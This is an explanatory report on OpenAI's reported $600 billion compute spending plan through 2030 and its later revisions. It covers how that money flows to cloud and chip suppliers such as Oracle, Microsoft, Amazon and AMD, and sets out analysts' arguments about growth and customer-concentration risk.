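# Effects of OpenAI's $600 billion compute plan on chip and cloud suppliers

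## OpenAI's 2026 spending plan and how the money reaches suppliers

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, needs very large amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, but owns little of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI rents its capacity from other companies, in 2026 mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030.

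Most of that money would go to a fairly small group of companies. Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon run large general cloud businesses, while CoreWeave is a specialist AI cloud, which mainly rents out AI chips. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design the chips, and other companies manufacture them and make the memory used with them. The suppliers' shareholders and lenders want to know how much of the business depends on OpenAI, which still spends far more than it earns. Some analysts expect the plan to bring suppliers years of growth. Some think the suppliers depend too much on one customer, and others worry mostly about the suppliers that borrowed to build.

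### The February figures

The figures came from unnamed sources. Babu and Rooprai, writing for Reuters on February 20, attributed the $600 billion to one source familiar with the matter, who also said that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13 billion, above its projection of $10 billion. Ghaffary (2026), writing for Bloomberg the same day in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, also relied on one person, who asked for anonymity because the matter was private. CNBC had first reported that revenue forecast, which is more than twenty times the 2025 figure. Reuters and Bloomberg may have had the same source, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent sources would provide.

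Neither story defines "compute spending". Cloud rent normally covers chips, building and electricity in a single price, while a company that builds its own data center pays for each separately, as OpenAI has started to do. *OpenAI raises its projected compute spending to $750B through 2030* (2026), a Shopifreaks newsletter item based on a Wall Street Journal report, describes a $20 billion commitment to a site in Effingham County, Georgia, which OpenAI is designing and developing itself. OpenAI has contracted for 3.2 gigawatts of electricity there between 2028 and 2032. It is unknown whether the February figure allowed for chips and power at such a site.

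The starting year is also missing, but it probably matters less because OpenAI's bill for 2025 must be small compared with what it plans to pay in 2029 or 2030. OpenAI's disclosures, as reported by Epoch AI, put its data center capacity, measured by electrical power, at 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

### How $600 billion relates to $1.4 trillion

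Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company had committed to spend $1.4 trillion to develop 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. The $600 billion plan looks like a retreat from that figure. Futurism interpreted it that way, noting that the new target was well under half of the old one and suggesting that Altman had realized the company had taken on more than it could handle.

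Another possibility is that the two numbers measure different things. Dividing $1.4 trillion by 30 gigawatts gives about $47 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the cost of building a gigawatt of capacity. OpenAI executives put that cost at around $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*, and a headline total of $1 trillion came from multiplying that price by the 20 gigawatts OpenAI had then arranged. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates $41 billion. The $1.4 trillion was therefore probably the construction cost of everything, whoever paid for it. OpenAI rents most of its data centers, so its payments through the end of 2030 cover only a few years' rent on those open by then, and the rest of the rent comes later.

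OpenAI's later statements to investors fit this second reading. In a memo quoted in Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, the company wrote that it had identified more than 8 gigawatts and was "planning 30GW by 2030". Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (2026) dates that target to April, two months after the supposed cut. At the end of April, OpenAI announced that it had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule*, 2026).

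The price in OpenAI's largest contract allows a rough calculation of whether $600 billion would cover the rent on its computing capacity if that capacity grows from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 30 at the end of 2030. PYMNTS's *Oracle and OpenAI Strike $300 Billion Cloud Agreement for AI Infrastructure*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives the terms as $300 billion over five years for 4.5 gigawatts, starting in 2027. That is $60 billion a year, or $13.3 billion a year for each gigawatt.

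If capacity grows by the same percentage every year (about 74%), OpenAI pays for roughly 51 gigawatt-years, which costs about $680 billion at Oracle's price. If OpenAI adds the same number of gigawatts every year instead, it pays for 80 gigawatt-years, which costs more than $1 trillion. The $600 billion figure from February is therefore compatible with 30 gigawatts only if most of the capacity arrives near the end of the decade. This estimate is rough because other suppliers charge different prices and the gigawatt figures may not all measure the same thing. In Epoch AI's reading, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts most likely covers only the computing equipment, without cooling. The estimate still shows that the spending and capacity plans can be consistent, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown, since a company that had quietly delayed construction by a year or two would produce the same two figures.

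### Revisions since February

If $600 billion was a cut, it did not last long. The Information's *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* already describes forecasts of $665 billion for running and training AI through 2030, and Parekh also dates that figure to early 2026. The difference may reflect rounding, different definitions, or a real change within weeks.

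In July the Wall Street Journal reported a new projection of around $750 billion through 2030. According to OODA Loop (2026), which quotes the article, the increase came from new agreements with cloud providers, and the spending had caused tension between Altman and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, before a planned stock market listing. The source was again one unnamed person.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, relays a Financial Times report of a third, higher figure, also from July. A presentation that OpenAI had prepared for a computing deal put "compute and infrastructure" at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, and 2030 revenue at $350 billion. Stan calculates that the spending figure is 43% above February's and warns that part of the difference may come from different definitions, because the February figure covered compute only. The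 same warning applies to the $750 billion figure. OpenAI is unlikely to have changed its plan by $106 billion within July, so the two July totals probably cover different things. Every OpenAI projection reported since February has been above $600 billion.

### From OpenAI's account to the memory maker

Under the Oracle contract, five years of rent on a gigawatt come to about $67 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that building that gigawatt costs $41 billion, with about two-thirds going to computing equipment and one-third to real estate and power infrastructure. Of each dollar OpenAI pays in rent, about 40 cents therefore cover equipment and 20 cents cover the building and its power infrastructure. The remaining 40 cents have to cover electricity, staff and interest, and Oracle keeps whatever is left as profit. If the gigawatt costs $50 billion to build, equipment takes half of each dollar.

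Most of the equipment money goes to a chip designer such as Nvidia, sometimes through a company that assembles the servers. Under Amazon's first contract with OpenAI, for example, Amazon will provide capacity on hundreds of thousands of Nvidia processors, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI, Amazon strike $38 billion deal for ChatGPT maker to use AWS*. Under a November 2026 deal, the cloud company TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity based on chips from AMD, another designer, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). The chip designer then pays a manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, and buys high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, from companies such as SK Hynix and Micron.

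Each of these companies correctly records a sale. Oracle books the full dollar as revenue, Nvidia or AMD books most of the 40 cents, and the chip manufacturer and the memory maker book parts of that again. Adding up the suppliers' sales therefore gives roughly $1.40 or more for every dollar OpenAI spends. Announced deals can overlap in the same way. AMD has an agreement to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of chips, and if a cloud company such as TensorWave buys those chips and rents them to OpenAI, the AMD deal and the cloud deal include some of the same money.

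The cash moves in nearly the opposite order. Nvidia has to order processors, memory and networking gear more than a year ahead, often under prepaid contracts that it cannot cancel, according to a company filing cited by Fortune (2025). OpenAI begins to pay only after the cloud provider has bought and installed the finished servers. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) covers an estimate by Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, who says that providers hand over capacity in batches and that OpenAI's costs build up as sites open instead of falling due when it signs.

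The cloud provider therefore carries the cost for years. At Oracle's rate of $13.3 billion a year, a gigawatt that cost $41 billion to build takes about three years to bring in that much rent, before electricity and interest. That rate is not unusual for a long contract. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, a newsletter on market structure, calculates that five-year contracts on file pay $9.7 million to $18.7 million a year per megawatt, which puts Oracle's $13.3 million near the middle. Contracts of three to six months pay about $40 million a year per megawatt, so a provider that signs for five years accepts a much lower price in return for a long-term customer.

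Someone has to supply the money in the meantime. After raising $20 billion, Oracle felt it had to say publicly in November 2026 that its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time is more than their operations bring in. The timing of payments also determines which suppliers are hurt if OpenAI falls short. The memory maker will already have been paid, but the cloud provider will have a building full of chips, and the chip designer may still have parts on order.

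### What a contract looks like in a supplier's accounts

A supplier recognizes revenue from a five-year contract as it delivers, not when it signs. Remaining performance obligations, or RPO, is the accounting measure of revenue that is under contract but not yet recognized. Backlog is a looser term for contracted future sales. Some companies set their own definition of backlog, which can be broader than RPO, so backlog figures are not always comparable between companies.

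Suppliers' future revenue is more certain when the customer has signed a take-or-pay contract, which obliges it to pay for reserved capacity even if that capacity goes unused. OpenAI's rival Anthropic has minimum-spend deals of this kind with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). No cancellation terms are public for most of OpenAI's contracts.

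Customer concentration is the share of a supplier's revenue, backlog or unpaid bills that comes from one customer. These shares can differ so much that one analyst can call a supplier heavily dependent on OpenAI, another can call its exposure trivial, and both can cite correct numbers. For example, a cloud company might have $50 billion of revenue this year, including $2 billion from OpenAI, and a $400 billion backlog of signed contracts, including a $200 billion OpenAI deal that starts in two years. OpenAI would then account for 4% of its revenue and 50% of its backlog. Losing OpenAI would barely affect this year's results, but it would halve the backlog, and the company might already have bought land and chips to serve the deal.

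Oracle's situation is similar. Mark (2026), in *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*, puts the share of that business due to become revenue within a year at 13%, or roughly $86 billion. The source is an investment blog, but a low share is to be expected because the largest contract begins in 2027 and runs for five years.

Disclosure rules widen the gap. American companies must report any customer that provides at least 10% of a year's revenue, so the hypothetical company above could leave OpenAI out of that disclosure. In a companion piece on suppliers' filings, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) observe that every numerical threshold for what a company must disclose about a customer or deal applies to a single year or transaction. A contract that pays mostly in 2029 can stay below all of these thresholds for some time.

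### The contracts beside the plan

OpenAI has no public filings, so any list of its commitments has to draw on suppliers' filings, company announcements and press reports. The largest commitment is the $300 billion Oracle contract, which is part of Stargate. OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion venture, but Bloomberg reports that it has since become a general brand for OpenAI's data center plans. The second largest is OpenAI's commitment, made when it restructured in October 2025, to buy a further $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

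Amazon's share has grown fastest. Its agreement with OpenAI started in November 2025 at $38 billion over seven years. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a wider partnership and an investment by Amazon. By July the agreement stood at $138 billion over eight years, according to fbroker.kz's *Расходы OpenAI на облачные услуги могут достичь к 2030 году $750 млрд* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. Analysts quoted in the Barron's article *OpenAI Is Going on a Massive Spending Spree* modeled Amazon's share of OpenAI's spending outside Oracle and Stargate at 15% in 2026 and 38% by 2030.

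The other deals are smaller or harder to price. Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips and also hosts them, agreed in January 2026 to provide 750 megawatts of computing capacity through 2028. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put the deal's value at more than $10 billion, citing people familiar with it. The investor Tomasz Tunguz estimates that the AMD agreement is worth up to $90 billion in hardware sales.

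| Supplier | Size | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion (4.5 gigawatts) | Five, from 2027 | PYMNTS |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | No schedule published | AIStockWire |
| Amazon | $138 billion, including the first $38 billion | Eight | fbroker.kz |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | No single end date reported | 杨 |
| Cerebras | More than $10 billion (750 megawatts) | Through 2028 | Bloomberg |
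| TensorWave | 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity | Six | Dina |
| AMD (chips) | 6 gigawatts, perhaps $90 billion | From the second half of 2026 | Tunguz |

AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts, at face value and including "up to" amounts. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon account for $688 billion, which matches the sum AIStockWire gives for contracts without public cancellation terms. The other $42.4 billion belongs to CoreWeave and Cerebras. CoreWeave's share is $22.4 billion, which leaves $20 billion for Cerebras. That is about double the January figure, so AIStockWire must be using a larger or later version of the Cerebras deal.

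The total is the sum of five headline numbers, and its match with press reports shows only that they all rely on the same announcements. Some of the numbers are maximums rather than guaranteed revenue, as Moerdler points out about CoreWeave's $22.4 billion. Others may already be out of date. The July summary at fbroker.kz lists Oracle as supplying 6 gigawatts, compared with 4.5 in the original contract, but gives no new price.

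The contracts total $730.4 billion, 22% more than the $600 billion plan, but some of them run past 2030, when the plan ends. Tunguz spreads the Oracle contract evenly over 2027 to 2031, which puts $60 billion of it in 2031. If Amazon's $138 billion is also spread evenly, over eight years from early 2026, about $50 billion more falls after 2030. That leaves about $620 billion within the plan's period, and less if Microsoft's $250 billion extends into the 2030s, which it may.

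In November, Moerdler published his own estimate of $614 billion through 2030 for the agreements OpenAI and its suppliers have disclosed, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. His figure is close to $620 billion partly by luck. Adding 2031 brings it to $798 billion, more than AIStockWire's whole total, so he must be including agreements that AIStockWire leaves out or pricing some of them higher.

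Even so, both approaches give similar results. The contracts already signed use up the entire February plan, which helps explain why the projection rose once OpenAI had signed more of them. Subtracting Moerdler's estimate from the $750 billion projection leaves about $136 billion through 2030 for chips that OpenAI buys directly, the Georgia site and suppliers that have yet to sign. Subtracting it from the $856 billion in the July presentation leaves about $240 billion, if that figure covers the same kinds of spending. Both remainders could be larger, because Moerdler assumes that every contract runs on schedule. Late data centers would push payments past 2030 and canceled projects would remove them, and some of the delays would be unrelated to OpenAI's ability to pay.

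## The case that OpenAI's spending gives suppliers years of growth

Optimists assume that suppliers will deliver what OpenAI has contracted for and that OpenAI will pay. In December 2025, Axios' *Why OpenAI will be the AI stock kingmaker in 2026* described investors who preferred technology companies with strong ties to OpenAI. Jeffrey Favuzza, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, told Axios that the question for at least the first quarter of 2026 was "What is your tie to OpenAI?" He counted suppliers of chips, cloud capacity and data centers as winners, and makers of business software such as Adobe and Salesforce as losers. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, thought share prices still understated how much AI companies could gain. When Axios asked how worried he was that OpenAI might fail, Arya was unsure.

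AMD's stock had already risen sharply on an OpenAI deal. When AMD signed its 6-gigawatt agreement in October 2025, it gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares at a set price. AMD's shares rose nearly 24% that day, to $203.71, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Turns Wall Street, Retail Traders Ultra-Bullish After OpenAI GPU Deal* (2025). Jefferies raised its price target for AMD from $170 to $300, and Stifel raised its target from $190 to $240. Bank of America raised its target from $200 to $250 and Truist from $213 to $273, according to TipRanks' *Top Analysts Rush to Raise AMD Stock Price Targets*.

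Some of the brokers' enthusiasm was about customers other than OpenAI. William Stein of Truist took the deal as proof that buyers now saw AMD as a partner rather than just a price comparison for Nvidia. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research expected other large cloud companies to try AMD's chips if the installation at OpenAI succeeded.

Optimists argue that demand for AI exceeds the supply of compute, that OpenAI's revenue is growing fast enough to fund its purchases, that contracts let suppliers see their revenue years ahead, and that $600 billion is a very large order even though it is less than the $1.4 trillion OpenAI once talked about.

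### Demand exceeds supply

According to *AI Capex 2026* (Patience, 2026), all the large cloud companies were reporting in early 2026 that supply rather than demand limited their sales. Microsoft had $80 billion of cloud orders that it could not fill because it lacked electricity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was earning money from AI capacity as fast as it could install it.

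When Nvidia announced its results on February 25, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, generalized from the shortage, arguing that cloud companies need more chips to increase their revenue. "Compute is revenues," he told analysts, as Gerut (2026) reports in *What AI bubble?*. Cloud companies earn money by selling tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models produce, and they cannot produce more tokens without more chips. Huang's argument holds as long as customers want more tokens than the cloud companies can produce at a profitable price.

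The shortage continued through the year. In August, according to WealthUp, Stein relayed Nvidia's statement that demand would support 100% sales growth the following year but supply would limit growth to 70%. In September, OpenAI still considered itself very short of compute, according to a New York Times report relayed by 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. They also cite Huang as saying that supply covered about 70% of demand. That may be a garbled version of the August statement, because growing 70% when demand would support 100% would meet 85% of demand. By November, analysts were trimming their forecasts of AI construction, yet companies that rent out chips still reported customers waiting for years, according to Thoelcke (2026) in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*.

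Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell compute and benefit from describing demand as strong. Still, Nvidia's quarterly revenue had grown 73% in a year, which is hard to explain without a real shortage. The larger problem is that OpenAI accounts for part of the demand. A cloud company may have no spare capacity because OpenAI has reserved it, so the shortage is weak evidence about how suppliers would do without OpenAI.

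### OpenAI's revenue is growing quickly

OpenAI ended 2025 with about $20 billion of annualized revenue (recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year), which Patience describes as three times the level of a year earlier. To get from $13 billion of actual revenue in 2025 to $280 billion in 2030, OpenAI would have to grow by about 85% a year. That is much slower than its growth in 2025, but few companies of any size have kept up such a rate for five years.

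Altman defended the commitments on a podcast on November 1, 2025, saying that OpenAI's plans assumed rising revenue. The trading platform iTiger recounts that he also answered an investor's doubts with "If you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer." This remark matters to suppliers because OpenAI pays for some of its compute with investors' money. It shows that Altman expected investors to keep providing that money, but not that revenue from customers will eventually replace it.

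Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave fell in April 2026 after reports that OpenAI had missed some of its targets. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management told Fortune (2026) that he believed the reports but thought investors were "over-analyzing", because OpenAI was still growing and AI was still at an early stage. However, the plan depends on very fast growth. Even at 40% a year, OpenAI's revenue in 2030 would be about $70 billion, a quarter of the forecast.

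### Contracts make revenue visible

Analysts call revenue "visible" when a supplier already knows which orders it will come from. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company had $500 billion of visible revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin chips over 2025 and 2026. In February 2026 she expected Nvidia to exceed that figure, with shipments scheduled into 2027, according to Kiplinger's *Nvidia Earnings* (2026).

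Analysts mostly responded to Nvidia's February results by raising their price targets. JPMorgan raised its target from $250 to $265, and UBS found it "hard to see" why the shares had not risen (investingLive's *NVIDIA gets fresh Wall Street backing*, 2026). Bank of America and Citi moved theirs to $300 (Newsquawk's *Sell-side on Nvidia (NVDA)*). Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein saw "zero signs of slowing" in demand (Morningstar's *Why Nvidia's stock is falling despite a historic earnings beat*).

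These notes support the case for growth in AI chips more than the case for OpenAI as a customer. Slightly over half of Nvidia's data center revenue came from the large cloud companies, which rent only some of their chips to OpenAI. Bank of America also pointed to Nvidia's supply commitments, which had more than tripled in a year to $95 billion. These commitments show that Nvidia expects the orders, but they would become a burden if the orders didn't come.

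OpenAI's contracts matter more directly to the cloud companies. According to Longport's *BNP Paribas*, OpenAI's Azure commitment eased investors' worries about Microsoft. Particle's *Analysts Rally Behind AI Leaders as Backlogs Swell and Competition Intensifies* summarizes notes from two brokers, TD Cowen and Bernstein. TD Cowen cited Amazon's first $38 billion contract with OpenAI, along with a $200 billion backlog, as a sign that Amazon's cloud business was speeding up. Bernstein argued that data center capacity largely determined how fast Microsoft could turn demand into revenue.

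### First reactions to the $600 billion figure

Days after the February 20 reports, Stefan Slowinski of the bank BNP Paribas told clients that the new figure did "not necessarily reflect increased caution at OpenAI". According to iTiger's *BNP Paribas Analysis*, he considered it broadly consistent with spending $1.4 trillion by 2033, because most of the money would be spent after 2030. OpenAI would then have to spend $800 billion from 2031 to 2033, or about $267 billion a year. That is possible, and Slowinski thought OpenAI might already be planning to spend more than $200 billion a year by 2030. But Moerdler's estimated peak of $184 billion in 2031 is well below the $267 billion average, so OpenAI would have to sign many more contracts.

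Slowinski's calculation also treats the $1.4 trillion as OpenAI's own spending, not as a construction cost shared with its suppliers. Chris Danely of Citi made a similar assumption in the autumn of 2025, in an analysis that SemiWiki reproduces. He multiplied the 26 gigawatts in OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD by $50 billion per gigawatt and concluded that OpenAI's capital expenditure would reach $1.3 trillion by 2030. If the $1.4 trillion was a shared construction cost, the optimists can explain the February figure without assuming heavy spending after 2030.

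In either case, $600 billion spread over five years is $120 billion a year, more than half of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue from all its customers in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. The July increase to $750 billion strengthened this part of the argument. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, explains the increase as an attempt to give OpenAI's models an edge while companies compete for compute.

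OpenAI's spending may not bring growth to every supplier. Slowinski was unsure whether Microsoft and Oracle would benefit from the rise in OpenAI's near-term compute budget, because Amazon was reportedly about to invest in OpenAI and might win the extra business.

### From a contract to a price target

A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share will be worth, usually in about a year. To derive one from a chip contract, the analyst first estimates how many gigawatts the customer will install each year. The analyst divides that by the power each chip needs, including power for its cooling and networking, to get the number of chips, then multiplies by the price per chip to get the revenue. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts in total, a gigawatt runs 500,000 chips, which bring in $15 billion at $30,000 each. The analyst then subtracts costs and tax, divides the profit by the number of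 shares, and multiplies these earnings per share by a "multiple", the price investors will pay for each dollar of annual earnings.

Tom O'Malley of Barclays published most of these steps for AMD, as TipRanks' *The OpenAI Effect* reports. He spread the 6 gigawatts over five years, or 1.2 gigawatts a year, and assumed about $15 billion of revenue per gigawatt. That comes to $18 billion a year, or $4.5 billion a quarter. He estimated that the deal would add $1.30 to AMD's quarterly earnings per share. A shorter TipRanks summary shows that his forecast for the whole company was then $3 a quarter, or $12 a year. O'Malley raised his price target from $200 to $300, which is 25 times that annual figure.

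The OpenAI deal provides $5.20 of the $12, and therefore $130 of the $300. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out small effects from the warrants.

| Assumption | Annual earnings per share | Value of one share |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays' figures, multiple of 25 | $12.00 | $300 |
| Multiple of 30 | $12.00 | $360 |
| Multiple of 20 | $12.00 | $240 |
| Revenue per gigawatt, yearly deliveries or profit margin 20% lower | $10.96 | $274 |
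| OpenAI takes half the chips by the end of 2030 | $9.40 | $235 |
| OpenAI takes none | $6.80 | $170 |

The estimated value of AMD's shares depends most on the price-earnings multiple. Lowering the multiple by 20% reduces the estimate by $60 a share, while lowering revenue per gigawatt by 20% reduces it by $26, because the multiple applies to all of AMD's earnings and the contract's terms affect only the part from OpenAI. The contract doesn't set the multiple, which mainly reflects how fast investors expect earnings to grow. If OpenAI bought nothing, AMD's earnings would be $6.80 a share, and investors would probably lower the multiple too. At a multiple of 20, each share would be worth $136.

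The implied profit margin may also be too high. AMD has roughly 1.6 billion shares, so $1.30 a share is about $2.1 billion of profit on $4.5 billion of sales, or 46%. Nvidia, which dominates the market, kept 56% of its revenue as profit in fiscal 2026. AMD can earn a higher margin on additional sales than its average, since it has to pay for much of its research anyway, but 46% is still a demanding assumption for the weaker competitor. O'Malley himself expected delays, because much of the infrastructure did not exist yet.

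Other analysts valued the same contract differently. According to TipRanks' *AMD price target raised to $300 from $200 at Melius Research*, Reitzes also arrived at $300, but from 2027 earnings of $10 a share, which implies a multiple of 30. In *AMD and OpenAI partnership*, Morningstar doubled its forecast for AMD's 2029 AI chip revenue from $20.7 billion to $42.2 billion. That increase is larger than O'Malley's $18 billion a year, but Morningstar valued AMD at only $210 a share. The analysts therefore probably disagreed less about how many chips OpenAI would buy than about how much AMD would earn on them and how to value those earnings.

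By June 2026, Barclays had raised its AMD price target to $665, according to the Miami Herald's *Barclays resets AMD stock price target*. By then O'Malley was citing a change in the kind of work AI systems do, so the increase is weak evidence that the October calculation was right.

### Whether OpenAI can pay

All of these estimates assume that OpenAI pays its bills, and it needs outside money to do so. HSBC's analysts concluded in November 2025 that OpenAI would need fresh capital beyond 2030 even if it attracted many more paying subscribers (Fortune, 2025). On February 2, 2026, Oracle's shares opened higher on a plan to raise up to $50 billion, then closed lower after the company expressed confidence that OpenAI could raise the funds to meet its commitments (Roytburg (2026), in *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds*). The statement reminded investors that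 OpenAI still had to find the money.

The broker Wedbush dismissed the worry the same day, telling investors to "see forest through the trees" and calling the dispute over Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI a "mini soap opera", Quartz reports. Altman wrote that OpenAI hoped to be a "gigantic customer" of Nvidia for a very long time.

Later that month, Slowinski noted that the new plan included a revenue forecast as well as spending, so investors could estimate how much cash OpenAI would use before it supported itself. OpenAI was close to completing a funding round of more than $100 billion, and he thought it might need about $80 billion more after that. Based on these figures, he judged that Microsoft and Oracle faced less risk of OpenAI failing to pay them in the near term.

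This answer conflicts with the premise that contracts let suppliers predict their revenue. If OpenAI can adjust its purchases to its revenue, it is less likely to run out of money, but suppliers can't count on the full value of their contracts. If it must pay the full value regardless, suppliers can rely on the contracts only while OpenAI has the cash. Its signed contracts already take up roughly the whole February plan, so it would have to delay or renegotiate some of them to spend much less. Slowinski's conclusion covered only the near term, before the largest payments are due.

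## The case that suppliers depend too much on one loss-making customer

Slowinski thought Microsoft and Oracle had little to fear from OpenAI in the near term. Critics worry more about the later years, when the contracts require OpenAI to pay far more than it earns today. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. OpenAI accounts for a large part of several suppliers' backlogs.
2. OpenAI loses money and needs investors to keep funding it.
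3. The suppliers are spending now on capacity that OpenAI will pay for later.
4. A funding problem at OpenAI would therefore hit many companies at once.

Suppliers' own figures support the first premise. Microsoft attributes about 45% of its RPO to OpenAI. The credit rating agency S&P puts OpenAI's share of Oracle's $638 billion RPO at roughly half, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. The writer and podcaster Ed Zitron, a persistent critic, estimates that OpenAI accounts for more than $800 billion of all suppliers' RPO (Zitron (2026), in *Monologue*), somewhat above AIStockWire's count of $730.4 billion.

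OpenAI told investors in 2024 that it expected no profit until 2029 and might lose $44 billion before then, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI turns to Oracle in historic $300 billion cloud partnership*. Funding can also become harder to get for reasons other than weak sales. The Decoder reports that SoftBank had to cut a loan backed by its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders struggled to value a private company.

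The third premise is true of the whole industry. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) projects that, through 2027, the largest cloud companies will keep spending more than their operations bring in. Much of that spending is unrelated to OpenAI. Meta, for example, builds mostly for its own products. Oracle's spending is more closely connected to OpenAI. By May 2026, Oracle had signed about $260 billion of data center leases, some of which start in 2027, according to Euronext.

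Suppliers that share a main customer can all lose it at once. Suppose an investor owns four suppliers, each with a different main customer, and each customer has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four suppliers lose their main customer is 1 in 10,000. If the four suppliers have the same main customer, it is 1 in 10. The average loss is the same in both cases, but when the customer is shared, owning four suppliers instead of one doesn't protect the investor from its failure. *Concentration Risk* (Zitron, 2026) uses the American credit union regulator's definition of the term, which covers any single exposure or group of exposures large enough to threaten an institution's health.

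A shared shock would still hurt some suppliers more than others. S&P thinks Microsoft, Amazon and Google could use much of the spare capacity themselves, while Oracle would have data centers it could not fill.

### The warnings about Oracle in September 2025

Oracle announced in September 2025 that its remaining performance obligations (contracted revenue it had not yet recognized) had reached $455 billion, up 359% in a year. Its shares rose 36% in one day, the largest daily gain in its history (Nolan, 2025, *Why OpenAI’s $300 billion deal with Oracle has set the ‘AI bubble’*). The Wall Street Journal then reported that most of the new business came from OpenAI, and warnings about relying on one customer followed within days.

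Some critics claimed that OpenAI will fail to pay its suppliers. Others made the weaker claim that it might fail to pay, and that investors in its suppliers earn too little for taking that risk. The weaker claim can be true even if OpenAI eventually pays in full. Suppose a contract adds $100 billion to a supplier's value if the customer pays and costs the supplier $50 billion in empty buildings if it doesn't. With an 80% chance of payment, the contract is worth $70 billion (80% of $100 billion, minus 20% of $50 billion). Investors who value it at $100 billion are overpaying by $30 billion, even though the customer will probably pay.

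The rating agency Moody's warned about Oracle's reliance on one customer but did not predict a default. It compared Oracle's data centers to project financing, in which lenders fund a single asset, such as a power station, and rely on the income from its buyers. It said Oracle's construction program was possibly the largest such project in the world, and that heavy reliance on one customer was always a key consideration in such cases (Cyprus Mail (2025)). Moody's expected Oracle's debt to grow faster than its earnings at first and its free cash flow (what remains after capex) to stay negative for an extended period. However, it left Oracle's rating unchanged, and its summary of the analysis also described the contracts' "tremendous potential" (Moody's (2025)).

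On September 25, the research firm Redburn advised clients to sell Oracle and set a price target of $175, according to Investing.com's *Oracle gets a new Sell rating on Wall Street* (2025). Redburn argued that in very large deployments for a single tenant, Oracle's role was "closer to that of a financier than a cloud provider". A company that borrows, buys chips and rents them to one tenant earns something like a lender's margin, even if the tenant is certain to pay. Yet investors were valuing Oracle's contracts as if they earned the much higher margins of ordinary cloud services. Redburn estimated that Oracle's five-year forecast for its cloud infrastructure business was worth only about $60 billion to shareholders.

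Some other comments were harsher. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, called the deal "peak bubble" and said OpenAI didn't have the money to pay, Nolan reports. Ophir Gottlieb of Capital Market Laboratories asked how a company with $10 billion of revenue could spend $60 billion a year. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, said he didn't believe in an AI bubble but found investors' confusion understandable.

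In *Oracle and OpenAI Are Full Of Crap*, Zitron argued that OpenAI could not pay for its $300 billion contract with Oracle and that Oracle could not build the data centers in time. He started from Oracle's forecast of $381 billion in cloud infrastructure revenue over its fiscal years 2026 to 2030. He assumed that OpenAI would pay the full $300 billion in those years, or 79% of that revenue, and concluded that it would owe Oracle about $110 billion in fiscal 2030 alone.

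That estimate is probably too high, because the contract starts in fiscal 2027 at the earliest and at least one of its five years falls after fiscal 2030. But even the contract's average of $60 billion a year was five times OpenAI's annualized revenue at the time, so the problem remains with a lower estimate.

Zitron's other predictions have had mixed results. He wrote that the AI industry had already begun to contract, yet demand for compute exceeded supply throughout 2026. He was more accurate about construction. By January 2026 several of Oracle's projects for OpenAI had reportedly slipped to 2028, and in September Zitron's sources told him that at most four of the eight buildings at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, were working. It is too early to tell whether OpenAI can pay, because its largest bills are still to come. When Oracle said in November that the contract was fully funded,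 it meant its own money for construction, not OpenAI's money for rent.

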